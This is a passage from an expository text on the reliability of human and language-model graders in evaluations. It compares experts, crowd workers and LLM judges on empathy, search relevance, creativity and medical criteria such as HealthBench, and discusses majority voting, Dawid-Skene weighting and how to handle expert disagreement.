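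| Experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Experts and crowd | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.70 |

(The crowd's figures follow the study's detailed results. Its text gives 0.63 as the highest value and in one place 0.20 as the median.)

The experts agreed most when the text contained a clear marker of what they were grading. The median kappa between them was 0.77 for practical advice, 0.76 for exploring the person's experiences and 0.69 for encouraging the person to say more. Graders can identify all three by looking for suggestions or questions. The median kappa was only 0.29 for whether the response communicates an understanding of the person's feelings, and 0.43 for a similar criterion in another framework. Kumar and colleagues point out that a transcript does not show what the writer intended or how the reader felt, so graders may have to guess when a criterion depends on either.

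The crowd's results do not support giving lay raters the criteria with clear markers and leaving the others to experts. The kappa between crowd and experts was 0.34 for practical advice, no better than the 0.37 for communicating an understanding. Across all 21 criteria, the experts' agreement with one another was only weakly related to their agreement with the crowd (a correlation of 0.17), but more strongly related to their agreement with Gemini (0.67).

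One of the study's examples suggests why. A response included the question "Anyone in your life you could reach out to?" Both the experts and the crowd worker counted it as an attempt to explore the person's experiences. The crowd worker rated the attempt strong, the highest mark available. The experts rated it weak, because the question is superficial and leaves the person to find support somewhere else. The raters had to judge how good the question was, and the written instructions did not settle that. The experts had received only a brief overview and the same criteria and scales as the crowd workers, so their ideas of "weak" and "strong" must have come mostly from their prior training. The crowd worker had up to an hour of training for the task, but this was evidently not enough to teach the same judgment.

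Crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 criteria. In one dataset, they found strong communication of understanding in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found it in only 20%. In another, among conversations with responses that the experts considered dismissive, 48% had at least one crowd worker who thought the response validated the person's feelings or showed understanding. No two experts ever disagreed in that way. One such response began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts marked as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something that happens to everybody. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowd workers give credit for good intentions. Averaging several crowd workers' ratings did not close the gap, which is systematic error if the experts' standard is the right one.

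### How the models did on empathy

Gemini's agreement with the experts reached the experts' median agreement with one another, 0.58, on 15 of the 21 criteria, while the crowd's reached it on just one. The study has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, and Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) says that models judge empathy almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. This is a fair description of the medians, but there are reasons to be careful with it.

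Gemini's prompt explained the theory of empathic communication and gave three examples from each dataset with the experts' scores, so the model had seen samples of the standard it had to apply. Kumar and colleagues also compared Gemini with the median rating of the three experts. That median is steadier than a single expert's rating, which makes a kappa of 0.60 easier to reach, so the table does not show that Gemini is as good as a fourth expert would be. But the crowd was compared with the same median and still did much worse.

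The medians also obscure Gemini's poor agreement with the experts on one of the most important criteria, whether the response dismisses the person's feelings. Gemini's kappa with the experts on this criterion was 0.17, while pairs of experts had kappas between 0.35 and 0.51. Despite its good overall record, Gemini would be little help to a developer who wanted to stop a chatbot from brushing off distressed users.

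The experts' authority is open to question too. All three co-wrote the study, and one of them trained with another. If they share a view of what good support looks like, that view explains part of their agreement. Experts from elsewhere might have agreed less with them, and perhaps less with a model that had learned from their examples.

### Search results and the person who asked

Search engines are tested by scoring them against human judgments of which documents are relevant to a query. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, asked whether it matters who the judges are. Their "gold" judges were experts in the search task who had also written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not written the topics, and "bronze" judges were neither. Agreement between the three groups was low, and the search systems' scores and rankings showed small but consistent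 changes depending on which group's judgments were used.

The abstract of this study exists in two versions with different conclusions. In the one on Microsoft's website, Bailey and colleagues say that bronze judges "may not be able to substitute" for experts, because the systems' relative performance changes. In the one listed by NIST, the US standards institute, under a different order of names, Soboroff, Bailey and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, say that bronze judges may be able to substitute, with some caution about relative performance. Both versions describe the differences as small and consistent, and both prefer gold judges. They disagree about how much a small difference matters, which depends on how close the search engines are in quality. Any of the three groups will probably show that one engine is far better than another, but a small consistent shift can reverse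 the order of two close engines.

Gold and silver judges were both experts, but the gold judges had also asked the questions themselves. An employee searching for information about parental leave knows whether she wants the policy or the application form, while a specialist in office search can only infer it from her query. This knowledge also lies outside the page, but it comes from having the need rather than from training. An evaluator can include some of it in a description of the topic, though rarely all of it.

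*Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found the same pattern in a test collection from 2019. Two new people re-judged every topic and often disagreed with the official labels, but the ranking of the search systems stayed much the same. The researchers also scored the human judges as if they were search systems, and the best systems' scores were indistinguishable from the humans'. The study puts a reasonable ceiling at about 0.81 on nDCG@10, a measure of how well a system orders its top ten results, on which 1 is perfect. A system that scores much higher may only be learning the official judges' preferences. So expert labels, like lay ones, can stop measuring improvement once systems are good enough, at least where a single judge's opinion of relevance decides the score.

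### Is a different grade a lay error or a different target?

A crowd worker who accepts a mistranslation is mistaken, because the correct rating depends on what the original text says. Crowd workers were less clearly mistaken about empathy. One of the four datasets in that study includes ratings by the people who had shared their problems, based on how the responses made them feel. On six of its nine criteria, the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. The experts agreed well with one another about whether a response would make the person feel understood, but they were poor at predicting whether it had.

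Kumar and colleagues also suggest that both groups may have been too kind. Recipients and crowd workers may both be reluctant to give a stranger's well-meant message a low mark, which would inflate their ratings in the same way. The available data can't distinguish between these explanations. But if the criterion is how the response makes the recipient feel, it is hard to see why the experts' opinion should overrule hers without independent evidence that her report is wrong.

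Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, collected 205 short science-fiction poems by students. Ten published poets and 106 other students rated the poems' creativity. The correlation between the two groups' average ratings was only 0.22. The students also gave higher ratings on average, 4.47 against 3.09. That comparison needs some caution because the highest average student rating, 6.88, is above the top of the stated scale of 1 to 6.

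Random error can't explain such a low correlation. The average rating had a reliability of 0.83 for the poets and 0.94 for the students. If both groups had been measuring the same quality, with only independent random errors, their averages should have correlated at about √(0.83 × 0.94), or 0.88. The students' average was reliable, but it mostly measured something other than the quality the poets were rating.

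However, the students' high reliability came from their number, not from strong agreement about the poems. For a panel of ten, the reliability would be 0.58 for students and 0.80 for poets. By the Spearman-Brown formula, that implies about 0.12 for one student and 0.29 for one poet. Each student's rating was mostly noise, and the students' weak shared taste showed only in the average of more than a hundred people.

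Whether that common taste is an error depends on what creativity means. The method in the study's title, the Consensual Assessment Technique, defines a creative work as one that experts in the field independently judge to be creative. By that definition, the students were wrong wherever they differed from the poets. The argument for this definition is that literary prizes and scientific awards work this way, and that experts know which ideas are new. A student may find an image original because she has not read the poems it comes from. But the definition also means that experts as a group cannot be wrong at the time, which is odd if the goal is to learn which poems ordinary readers will enjoy.

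Lay people do not always differ this much from experts. Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013), in *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, report a correlation of about 0.7 between the ratings that ten professional writers and 106 students gave to short stories. For random groups of ten students, the correlation averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76, so a small lay panel's agreement with the experts depended heavily on who was in it. Ratings from 41 "quasi-experts", who were trainee teachers, working English teachers and students of creativity research, had a correlation of 0.89 with the writers' ratings. Results for quasi-experts were mixed when the material was an engineering design for a mousetrap. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, likewise conclude from a review of the literature that novices may be a poor choice but quasi-experts a possible compromise. Raters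 with some training may therefore be able to replace professionals, but some subjects demand more training than others.

Earlier research described in the short-story study suggests that lay groups can have their own tastes, in which case disagreeing with experts doesn't make them wrong. In one experiment with children's musical compositions, two age groups of children agreed with each other but not with the teachers or music theorists. The three composers in that experiment did not agree among themselves. In research on films, critics' ratings correlated at 0.43 with college students' ratings, while ratings by users of a film website correlated at 0.72 with the critics' and 0.65 with the students'.

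When a lay rater disagrees with an expert, an evaluator can test whether she has made an error by giving her the information she lacked. Someone who has passed a fluent mistranslation will usually withdraw her verdict when she learns that the original means the opposite. A reader who likes a poem and calls it original may well withdraw the word "original" when she learns that its central image is a cliché, but still like the poem. In that case, her first rating combined a mistake about novelty with a preference that no expert can correct. Evaluators could avoid some of this confusion by asking about originality and enjoyment separately.

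### Applying this to the painkiller reply

A rater can't check a maximum dose from the reply alone, but the product information states it. A lay rater who has that information only needs to compare two numbers, as long as the reply gives a daily figure in the same units. If the reply says "no more than two tablets every four hours", she has to know the strength of the tablets and work out the daily total, so she is more likely to make a mistake.

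Emergency care is hard to grade on every count. If a reply tells a patient to rest when she should go to hospital, the error isn't visible in the text, because it is an omission. To notice it, the grader has to know, for example, that feeling sick after extra doses can be a sign of overdose. Written guidance will cover only some of the combinations of symptoms that patients describe. As chatbots improve, they will catch the obvious emergencies, leaving graders with the borderline ones. These items therefore need people with triage experience, but the work can still be divided. Clinicians can decide once, for each patient's message, whether a reply should advise going to hospital today, and lay raters can check whether it does.

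A grader can judge politeness from the text alone, and patients are the right raters if the evaluator wants to know how patients react. But if a hospital wants the chatbot to follow the rules it teaches its nurses, such as acknowledging a worry before giving instructions, the graders should know those rules. The empathy study suggests that an hour's training may not be enough to prepare them.

Patients should judge clarity too, but they may rate it as generously as the crowd workers rated empathy. That is another reason to ask them to explain what they would take rather than to give a rating.

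## Can several lay raters replace one expert?

A lay rater who is often wrong can still be useful in a group, because the others may be right where she is wrong. Lay raters also cost much less than experts, so an evaluator can often afford five or ten per item. Whether using more raters makes up for their lack of training depends on whether they tend to get the same items wrong.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

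Suppose five lay raters judge whether a chatbot's reply is safe. Each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that exactly *k* of them are right is

C(5, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(5 − *k*),

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* raters out of five. This gives 0.309 for three, 0.360 for four and 0.168 for all five. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time. Nine such raters reach 90% and twenty-five reach 98%, so nine lay raters could stand in for an expert who is right nine times out of ten.

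Now suppose the reply calmly tells a patient who has taken too many painkillers to get some rest. Few lay people know that her sickness may be a sign of overdose, so each rater has only a 10% chance of noticing the error. By the same formula, a majority of five raters would catch it only 0.9% of the time. With two possible verdicts, adding raters makes the majority more likely to be right if each rater is right more than half the time, and less likely if each is right less than half the time.

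Most evaluations contain both kinds of item. If 90% of the items are ordinary and 10% are like the overdose reply, a single lay rater is right on 64% of all items and a majority of five is right on 75%. The vote raises overall accuracy even though it removes nearly all the correct verdicts on the dangerous replies. Disagreement among the raters does not help to find these replies, because the five are unanimous on only 17% of the ordinary items but on 59% of the hard ones, where their unanimous verdict is nearly always wrong. An evaluator who sent only the contested items to an expert would therefore miss most of the worst errors.

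### Reading tasks in which a few lay raters were enough

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) tested the idea on five language tasks in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, collected ten labels for each item, and compared them with existing expert labels. In one task, workers rated 100 news headlines for six emotions and for valence (how positive or negative the headline was overall). Six experts had rated the same headlines. The table shows how well one expert's ratings correlated with the average of the other experts, how well the average of ten workers did, and how many workers it took to match the single expert.

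| Rating | One expert | Ten lay workers | Lay workers needed to match one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.459 | 0.675 | 2 |
| Disgust | 0.583 | 0.746 | 2 |
| Fear | 0.711 | 0.689 | more than 10 |
| Joy | 0.596 | 0.632 | 7 |
| Sadness | 0.645 | 0.776 | 2 |
| Surprise | 0.464 | 0.496 | 9 |
| Valence | 0.759 | 0.844 | 5 |

On average across all seven ratings, four workers matched one expert. But averaging would make expert ratings more reliable too. If the experts' errors are independent, the Spearman-Brown formula implies that the averages of two separate five-expert panels would correlate at about 0.87 for fear and 0.69 for anger. Ten workers reached 0.69 for fear and 0.68 for anger. So a small expert panel would clearly beat ten workers on fear but not on anger.

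For the other four tasks, Snow and colleagues report results with ten workers but not how many workers it takes to match one expert. On how similar two words are, the workers' average correlated at 0.952 with established ratings, about the same as the 0.958 from an earlier study with ten people. On whether one sentence follows from another, the majority was right for 89.7% of the pairs, while experts had agreed with one another on 91% to 96%. On which of two events came first, the majority was right 94% of the time, but there is no expert figure for comparison. On which kind of president a text meant, the majority differed from the expert label in one example out of 177, and the expert label was wrong. The label for "the Egyptian president" was the head of a company, and the workers voted nine to one against it.

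These are good results, but Snow and colleagues chose tasks they expected lay people to find natural and easy to learn. Workers needed only ordinary English and the text in front of them. Grading the overdose reply also requires medical knowledge, which none of the study's tasks required.

### Choosing raters whose biases cancel

News is a harder test because a reader can't tell from a story alone whether it is true. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) found that a small, politically balanced crowd of lay people agreed closely with professional fact-checkers on 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for fact-checking. The lay raters had no training and did no research. According to MIT News, they read only the headlines and lead sentences, and their ratings cost about $0.90 per story.

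One plausible reason is that many false stories clash with things people already know. The crowd's political balance also matters. If raters on one side of politics score a story two points too high and raters on the other side score it two points too low, the errors cancel in an evenly mixed crowd. But a larger crowd doesn't remove a bias that all its members share.

This only works if the evaluator knows about the bias and can find people with the opposite one. If most lay people remember an outdated maximum dose, no matching group errs the other way. Even with close agreement over 207 articles, lay raters can also misjudge particular stories. They are most likely to miss false stories that sound plausible, where most of them would make the same mistake, as with the overdose reply.

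### Weighting the votes with the Dawid-Skene method

A simple majority gives careless raters as much say as careful ones. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate how good each rater is without knowing the right answers. It describes each rater by a confusion matrix, a table of how often she gives each label to items of each true kind. The method works as follows:

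1. Give every item a provisional label, for example the majority's.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional ones to fill in her confusion matrix, and count how common each label is.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each item, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable.
4. Go back to step 2 with the new probabilities, and repeat until the results stop changing.

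For a pass-or-fail item, step 3 calculates

log [P(pass) / P(fail)] + Σ log [P(*y*ᵣ | pass) / P(*y*ᵣ | fail)],

where *y*ᵣ is the verdict of rater *r*, and the sum runs over all the raters of that item. A positive total means that a pass is more likely. With natural logarithms, a rater who is right 90% of the time on both kinds of item moves the total by 2.20, and one who is right 70% of the time moves it by 0.85. The better rater therefore outvotes two of the others but not three. A rater who tosses a coin has no weight, and one who is wrong 90% of the time counts in reverse.

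The matrices can also correct for leniency, such as the crowd's generous ratings of empathy. Suppose a rater passes 95% of good replies and 60% of bad ones. A pass from her adds only 0.46 to the total, but a fail subtracts 2.08 because she rarely fails a good reply.

Snow and colleagues used this weighting on two of their tasks, but they estimated the matrices from expert-labeled examples instead of alternating between steps 2 and 3. Accuracy was higher than with a plain majority vote, by an average of 4.0 percentage points on whether one sentence follows from another and 3.4 points on the order of events.

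The method assumes that every item has one true label, that raters make mistakes independently once that label is fixed, and that a rater is equally likely to err on all items with the same true label. The last two assumptions fail when some items need expertise. Suppose one of the five raters is a nurse, and she fails the overdose reply while the other four pass it. Step 1 labels the reply a pass, and step 2 counts her verdict as a mistake. Even if her record on other items gives her a weight of 2.20, the other four outvote her with weights of 0.85 each.

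Most of the raters also have to be better than chance. If all the true labels and every rater's matrix were reversed, the model would fit the grades about equally well, and only the initial majority vote favours one version over the other. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (Khattak and Salleb-Aouissi, 2018) reports simulations in which accuracy fell steeply for both majority voting and Dawid-Skene as the share of bad raters grew. A few expert labels delayed the fall. The simulations can't show how often real crowds have that many bad raters.

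### When the crowd settles on a tie

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, build on Dawid-Skene to handle comparisons in which a grader can prefer output A, prefer output B or call a tie. They applied their method to judgments from three experts, five crowd workers and a model grader on SummEval, the collection of summaries on which crowd workers agree more with one another than with experts.

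The crowd workers had almost identical confusion matrices. When the method inferred a tie, they called a tie 44% to 54% of the time. When it inferred that one summary was better, they chose that summary only 34% to 42% of the time. Zhang and colleagues think the workers share a habit of calling a tie when in doubt. The experts disagreed in more individual ways. One, for example, preferred B on 46% of the inferred ties and A on only 20%. If the crowd workers do share that habit, adding more of them would make a tie look more certain without showing which summary is better.

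One reason for caution is that eight raters are very few. Another is that the original raters scored summaries rather than comparing them. Zhang and colleagues converted those scores into comparisons, so a "tie" may only mean that someone gave two summaries the same mark.

The bigger problem is that SummEval has no true labels, and which group looks reliable depends on whether the model's grades are included. Zhang and colleagues estimated the confusion matrices once from human grades alone and once with the model's grades added. They then used each version to predict a left-out rater's labels from the other people's labels. With the human-only matrices, they correctly predicted 68.9% of the crowd's labels and 43.7% of the experts'. With the matrices that included the model's grades, the figures were 43.3% and 67.0%. Without the model, the five crowd workers outnumber the three experts and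 largely decide what counts as true. Adding the model's grades shifts the result towards the experts. So the method can show that the two groups judge differently, but not which is right.

### How much screening can repair

Some crowd errors come from carelessness, which evaluators can reduce. He, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, had 415 workers sort 3,177 fragments of biomedical abstracts into background, purpose, method, finding or other. Workers needed a good record on Mechanical Turk and had to watch a tutorial and pass a trial task. After each batch, the team checked samples of the work and kept workers who had done poorly out of later batches. Each fragment received 20 labels on each of two versions of the task's web page. The team compared the results with the labels of a doctor who had a PhD in genetics.

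Despite all this, most workers were right on only 20% to 30% of the fragments, and guessing at random among five categories would give 20%. The team then tried different ways of combining the labels. These are some of the accuracies for the more elaborate web page:

| Method | All workers | Without the barred workers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 44.2% | 49.0% |
| Dawid-Skene | 55.5% | 63.7% |
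| One-coin Dawid-Skene | 51.7% | 81.5% |

The one-coin version estimates a single accuracy for each worker instead of a full confusion matrix, so it has less to estimate. Removing poor workers improved majority voting only a little, but it greatly improved the one-coin method. Even with poor workers removed, the one-coin method reached only 67.1% with the simpler web page, so this combination isn't reliable. The 81.5% was the best result from 48 combinations of web page, screening rule and voting method, and He and colleagues could tell which was best only because they had expert labels for every fragment.

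One member of the team, a doctoral student in informatics, labelled all the fragments alone and got 85.9% right. A single careful person who was not a biologist did better than twenty screened workers at their best, which suggests that the workers mainly lacked care and familiarity with the categories rather than knowledge of biology. Screening could not resolve some of the remaining disagreements. In a sample of 200 disagreements between the best crowd labels and the doctor's, 65 involved text that could fit two categories.

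### What discarded labels cost

Screening also costs money. About a quarter of the $4,508 that He and colleagues spent on workers went to the trial task. Whether a crowd is still cheaper than better-qualified raters can depend on how one calculates the cost, as a study of pronouns illustrates.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people whether "they" in Reddit comments was plural, referred to one unspecified person, or referred to one particular person. The annotators included seven local students who had done well in linguistics classes and 41 crowd workers who said they had English language skills. The students were right 80.8% of the time and the crowd workers 68.5%, but with so few students the difference was not statistically significant.

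To imitate a researcher choosing good assistants, Hartmann removed anyone who scored below chance on comments that required a look at the surrounding discussion, and then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This eliminated 23 of the 41 crowd workers. The rule was bound to discard at least half of all the annotators, so the 56% is not a measure of how many workers were inattentive. It also eliminated five of the seven students, but Hartmann's cost comparison still counts all the students' labels as usable:

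| Cost of 100 labels | Crowd workers | Local students |
|---|---|---|
| All labels | $40.98 | $68.75 |
| Correct labels, nobody discarded | $59.82 | $85.13 |
| Usable labels, only crowd workers discarded | $93.33 | $68.75 |
| Usable labels, same rule for both groups | $93.33 | about $241 |

The last row follows from the number of students left after the rule was applied. Students are cheaper only if the evaluator discards crowd labels but keeps all the students' labels. That may be reasonable if she trusts how she recruited the students, but the figures don't show that crowd labels are generally more expensive.

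Discarding people may not be necessary. A majority vote of all 48 annotators was right on 86.2% of the comments, although their individual accuracy averaged about 70%. If their errors were independent, the expected figure would be about 90%, so the annotators probably shared some mistakes. The best single annotator, one of the students, scored 95.7%, but part of that may be luck, since this was the highest score among the 73 people in the whole study.

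One common mistake was arguably a fault in the standard. The instructions classed "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but many annotators treated them as referring to an unspecified person, so Hartmann revised the categories. As with the Egyptian president, it can be worth considering why a crowd disagrees with the expert.

### Why a careful lay rater can still miss the error

An attention check is a question that anyone paying attention can answer, so it catches people who click at random. It doesn't catch a conscientious worker who relies on an outdated maximum dose for a drug, and it may not catch a worker who passes the task to a language model. Training can correct the mistake about the dose if the right figure fits into the instructions. It helps less with judgements that rest on long practice, such as how urgently a patient with several vague symptoms needs help.

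Test items with known answers are a stronger check, but only for the kinds of error they contain. A worker who would miss every overdose can still score ten out of ten if the evaluator draws all ten items from ordinary replies. If she includes replies like the overdose one, few lay people will pass, and many of those who do will have relevant training. She will then be using the test to find experts, which may work better than asking people about their skills. In Hartmann's study, crowd workers who claimed English language skills did no better than those who didn't, who were right 69.0% of the time.

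## When experts disagree, what is the ground truth?

An expert's verdict is an unreliable ground truth if another expert would have given a different one. Physicians who grade medical chatbots often disagree, even when they apply the same written criterion. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well chatbots answer health questions, provides a large record of these disagreements.

### How physicians graded HealthBench

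HealthBench uses the language model GPT-4.1 to grade chatbots' replies against criteria that physicians wrote. Physicians also graded many replies themselves, so the model's grades can be compared with theirs. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the physicians' grades. Each item combined a conversation, a chatbot's reply and one of 34 criteria, and the physician marked the criterion as met or not met. The data included 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 29,511 items, 94.1% of which had exactly two graders.

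The physicians marked the criterion as met 77.0% of the time, and they split on 22.5% of the items. At that pass rate, they would agree 64.6% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), so Cohen's kappa is only about (0.775 − 0.646) / (1 − 0.646), or 0.36. Kappa rises to 0.38 when calculated over pairs of physicians, who disagreed about 22.0% of the time. These figures also imply that when one physician marked a criterion as not met, a second physician agreed only about half the time.

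GPT-4.1's macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.709. The physicians' macro-F1 against each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. GPT-4.1 therefore agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does, which makes it a reasonable substitute for one physician. But this agreement doesn't show that its grades are right, because the physicians disagreed with each other on more than a fifth of the items.

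### How much of the variation is disagreement?

To find out why the grades varied, Borgohain and Mariathas coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0 and fitted this model:

grade = average + criterion effect + physician effect + residual.

Differences in how easy the criteria were to meet accounted for 15.8% of the variance, and differences in how lenient the physicians were accounted for 2.4%. Neither explained the residual 81.8%. Since physician leniency accounted for so little, a few unusually harsh or lenient graders can't be the main cause of the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

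The model has no term for the item, so if every physician agrees that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, that difference becomes part of the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas therefore overstate the disagreement when they interpret the residual as a mixture of disagreement over particular items and inconsistency within individual physicians.

The disagreement rate lets us estimate how much of the residual comes from such differences. Two physicians' grades differ by 1 when they disagree and by 0 when they agree, so the average squared difference equals the disagreement rate, 0.220. That is twice the variance of the grades within an item, so the within-item variance is 0.110. Subtracting this and the 0.029 that criteria account for from the total variance of 0.181 leaves 0.042, which comes from differences between items that the physicians saw in the same way.

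| Source of variance | Published model | With a term for the item (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Physician's leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Item | no term | about 23% |
| Residual | 81.8% | about 58% |

The estimate is rough because the 0.220 comes from a separate model, but it suggests that more than a quarter of the published residual isn't disagreement. The rest is still more than half of the total variance, and it leaves single grades with little reliability. On any one criterion, the correlation between two physicians' grades of the same replies would be about 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.110), or 0.28. By the Spearman-Brown formula, an evaluator would need to average the grades of about ten physicians to reach a reliability of 0.8.

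Nobody knows how much of this disagreement comes from physicians contradicting themselves, because no physician graded the same item twice. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists diagnosed the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia (abnormal cells that aren't cancer), their second diagnosis matched their first only 53% of the time.

### Borderline replies and missing information

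Physicians disagreed most about replies of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the share of judgements in a reply's favour. Disagreement was 1.9% where that share was above 94%, but 38.5% where it was below half, a group that mixes borderline replies with plainly bad ones. Their fitted curve peaks in the middle and falls at both ends, partly because a reply that nearly everyone passes leaves little room for disagreement. The pattern was weaker but still present when they recalculated quality without the item's own grades. Similarly, different pathologists agreed on 75.3% of breast biopsies overall but on only 48% of those with atypia.

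Physicians also disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information or was unclear. Physicians had separately tagged the uncertainty in 711 of the conversations, which supplied 8,526 items. They split on 28.0% of the items where information was missing or unclear, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. The rate was almost the same, 13.4%, where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that current knowledge doesn't settle the answer.

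The patient with back pain shows how this could happen. If she doesn't say how many painkillers she has taken, one physician may assume a couple too many and another a dangerous overdose, and they will grade a reply that tells her to rest differently. But when the medical evidence is uncertain, two physicians can agree that the reply should admit it. Still, the comparison doesn't prove that missing information causes the disagreement. Conversations that lack information may also come with different criteria, for example whether the chatbot asks for more details, and items about seeking context had the highest disagreement of any theme, at 30.0%. (Emergency referrals came next, at 25.8%.)

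Borgohain and Mariathas say that the uncertainty tags explain only about 3.4% of the variation in whether physicians split. But with only two graders, chance decides many splits. If each physician has an 87% chance of passing a reply, two of them will split on about 23% of such replies, and nothing about the replies can predict which ones. The disagreement rates are easier to interpret. If physicians had split on the items with missing information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, disagreement over the tagged items would have been 13% instead of 19%.

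Physicians who graded items in their own field seemed to disagree about as often as those who didn't. This is weak evidence that specialty makes no difference, because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess each physician's specialty from the items that the physician had graded.

### Junior and senior physicians

When experts disagree, one option is to trust the most senior. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data on how much difference this might make. Its benchmark has 2,500 medical cases in Chinese, each with 30 criteria that a reply either meets or doesn't. Two groups of physicians graded 11 chatbots' replies to 250 of these cases, so each group made 82,500 decisions. The first group had 90 physicians, including 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training). The second had 45 fully qualified specialists, including six associate chief or chief physicians.

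The macro-F1 between the groups averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the chatbot. The groups were similarly strict, marking 51.0% and 54.3% of the criteria as met. These figures imply raw agreement of about 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. Raw agreement is almost the same as in HealthBench, but kappa is higher because passes and fails are more evenly balanced. This balance is partly by design, since Zheng and colleagues had removed cases on which three chatbots' replies scored above 50% in an earlier check.

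Agreement was lowest for replies by Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each, more than 28% of cases had a macro-F1 below 0.6, compared with about 6% for the three chatbots with the highest agreement. According to Zheng and colleagues, the difficult replies were often plausible overall but left important points implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or who shouldn't take a drug. A physician has to decide whether an implied warning meets the criterion. However, different physicians graded different chatbots, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the graders.

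These comparisons don't show which group is right, or that seniority causes the disagreement, since two groups of specialists might have differed just as much. Zheng and colleagues also trained a small model on physicians' grades of other chatbots' replies. It agreed with each group better than the groups agreed with each other, with a macro-F1 of 0.844 for the mostly junior group and 0.808 for the senior one. This may be because the model learned what physicians typically decide and lacks their individual lapses, though it may also have learned the mistakes they share.

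Experts also differ over what a good answer should contain. When physicians from leading Chinese hospitals answered 285 of the cases, other physicians judged that their answers met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten out of 30. Some of the missing points were probably ones a busy physician wouldn't bother to write down. Even so, a reply that fails a criterion isn't necessarily worse than what a good physician would have written.

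### Items with more than one defensible grade

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that graders sometimes disagree without anyone having made a mistake. They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where an item has more than one reasonable grade because the criterion can be interpreted in more than one way. For example, the criterion "warns the patient prominently" leaves open whether a warning in the second paragraph counts, and a careful physician might accept either verdict. The maximum dose isn't indeterminate, because the product information lists it.

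Evaluators usually make raters choose a single grade, which hides whether a rater would also have accepted a different one. Suppose seven of ten physicians pass a reply and three fail it. The two groups may firmly disagree, or all ten may consider both verdicts reasonable and seven may have given the reply the benefit of the doubt. A model grader that fails the reply contradicts seven physicians in the first case and none in the second.

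Requiring experts to choose a single grade when either is reasonable can lead an evaluator to pick the wrong model grader. Suppose 40 of 100 replies have one clear grade and the other 60 could reasonably pass or fail. Forced to choose, the physicians pass all 60. Grader A also passes these 60 but gets 10 of the clear replies wrong, so it matches the physicians on 90 replies. Grader B gets all 40 clear replies right but fails half of the others, so it matches them on only 70. A standard comparison would favour A, even though B made no real mistakes.

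Guerdan and colleagues tested the problem on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial language models. They compared the model an evaluator would choose if human raters each gave a single grade with the one she would choose if raters could mark every grade they considered reasonable. Where the gap was largest, the model chosen with single grades performed 31% worse, so the instructions given to raters can matter a great deal. But raters may mark several grades because they don't know the answer, rather than because the criterion allows more than one. A separate "I can't tell" option would help distinguish the two cases.

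### What to do with a split verdict

An evaluator can ask the experts to adjudicate, either by discussing the item until they agree or by letting another expert decide. This works well if someone has overlooked a fact, such as a drug interaction, because the others can point it out, but it works badly when the profession is divided. If 60% of physicians would pass a reply and two have split on it, a third will still fail it 40% of the time, so repeating the exercise with another physician could easily reverse the label. The evaluator should keep the original votes, so that users of the benchmark can see whether the experts agreed on a label or a tie-break decided it.

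If the item is at fault, rewriting it is better than asking more people to grade it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* draws much the same distinction as Harvey and colleagues, between items that lack context and items with a poorly defined concept. Each problem needs a different fix. The evaluator could add the number of tablets the patient with back pain has taken, and could specify that the warning must come before any other advice. But real patients leave out important details, and a test that always supplies them won't show whether a chatbot asks for them. To test that, it makes more sense to leave the message alone and change the criterion to "asks how many tablets the patient has taken".

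Careful experts sometimes disagree even when the item is clear. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that such variation isn't necessarily noise to be removed. An evaluator can instead keep the distribution of grades. If seven out of ten physicians pass a reply, the ground truth is then "70% pass", and a model grader that estimates a 70% chance of a pass gets full credit. The distribution also helps the evaluator tell whether a model grader's verdict is an outright error or a view that a minority of physicians share. However, this approach needs many graders per item, and most HealthBench items have two. It also treats all votes as legitimate, so if three of the ten physicians fail a correct reply because they remember an outdated maximum dose, the reply is wrongly labeled "70% pass".

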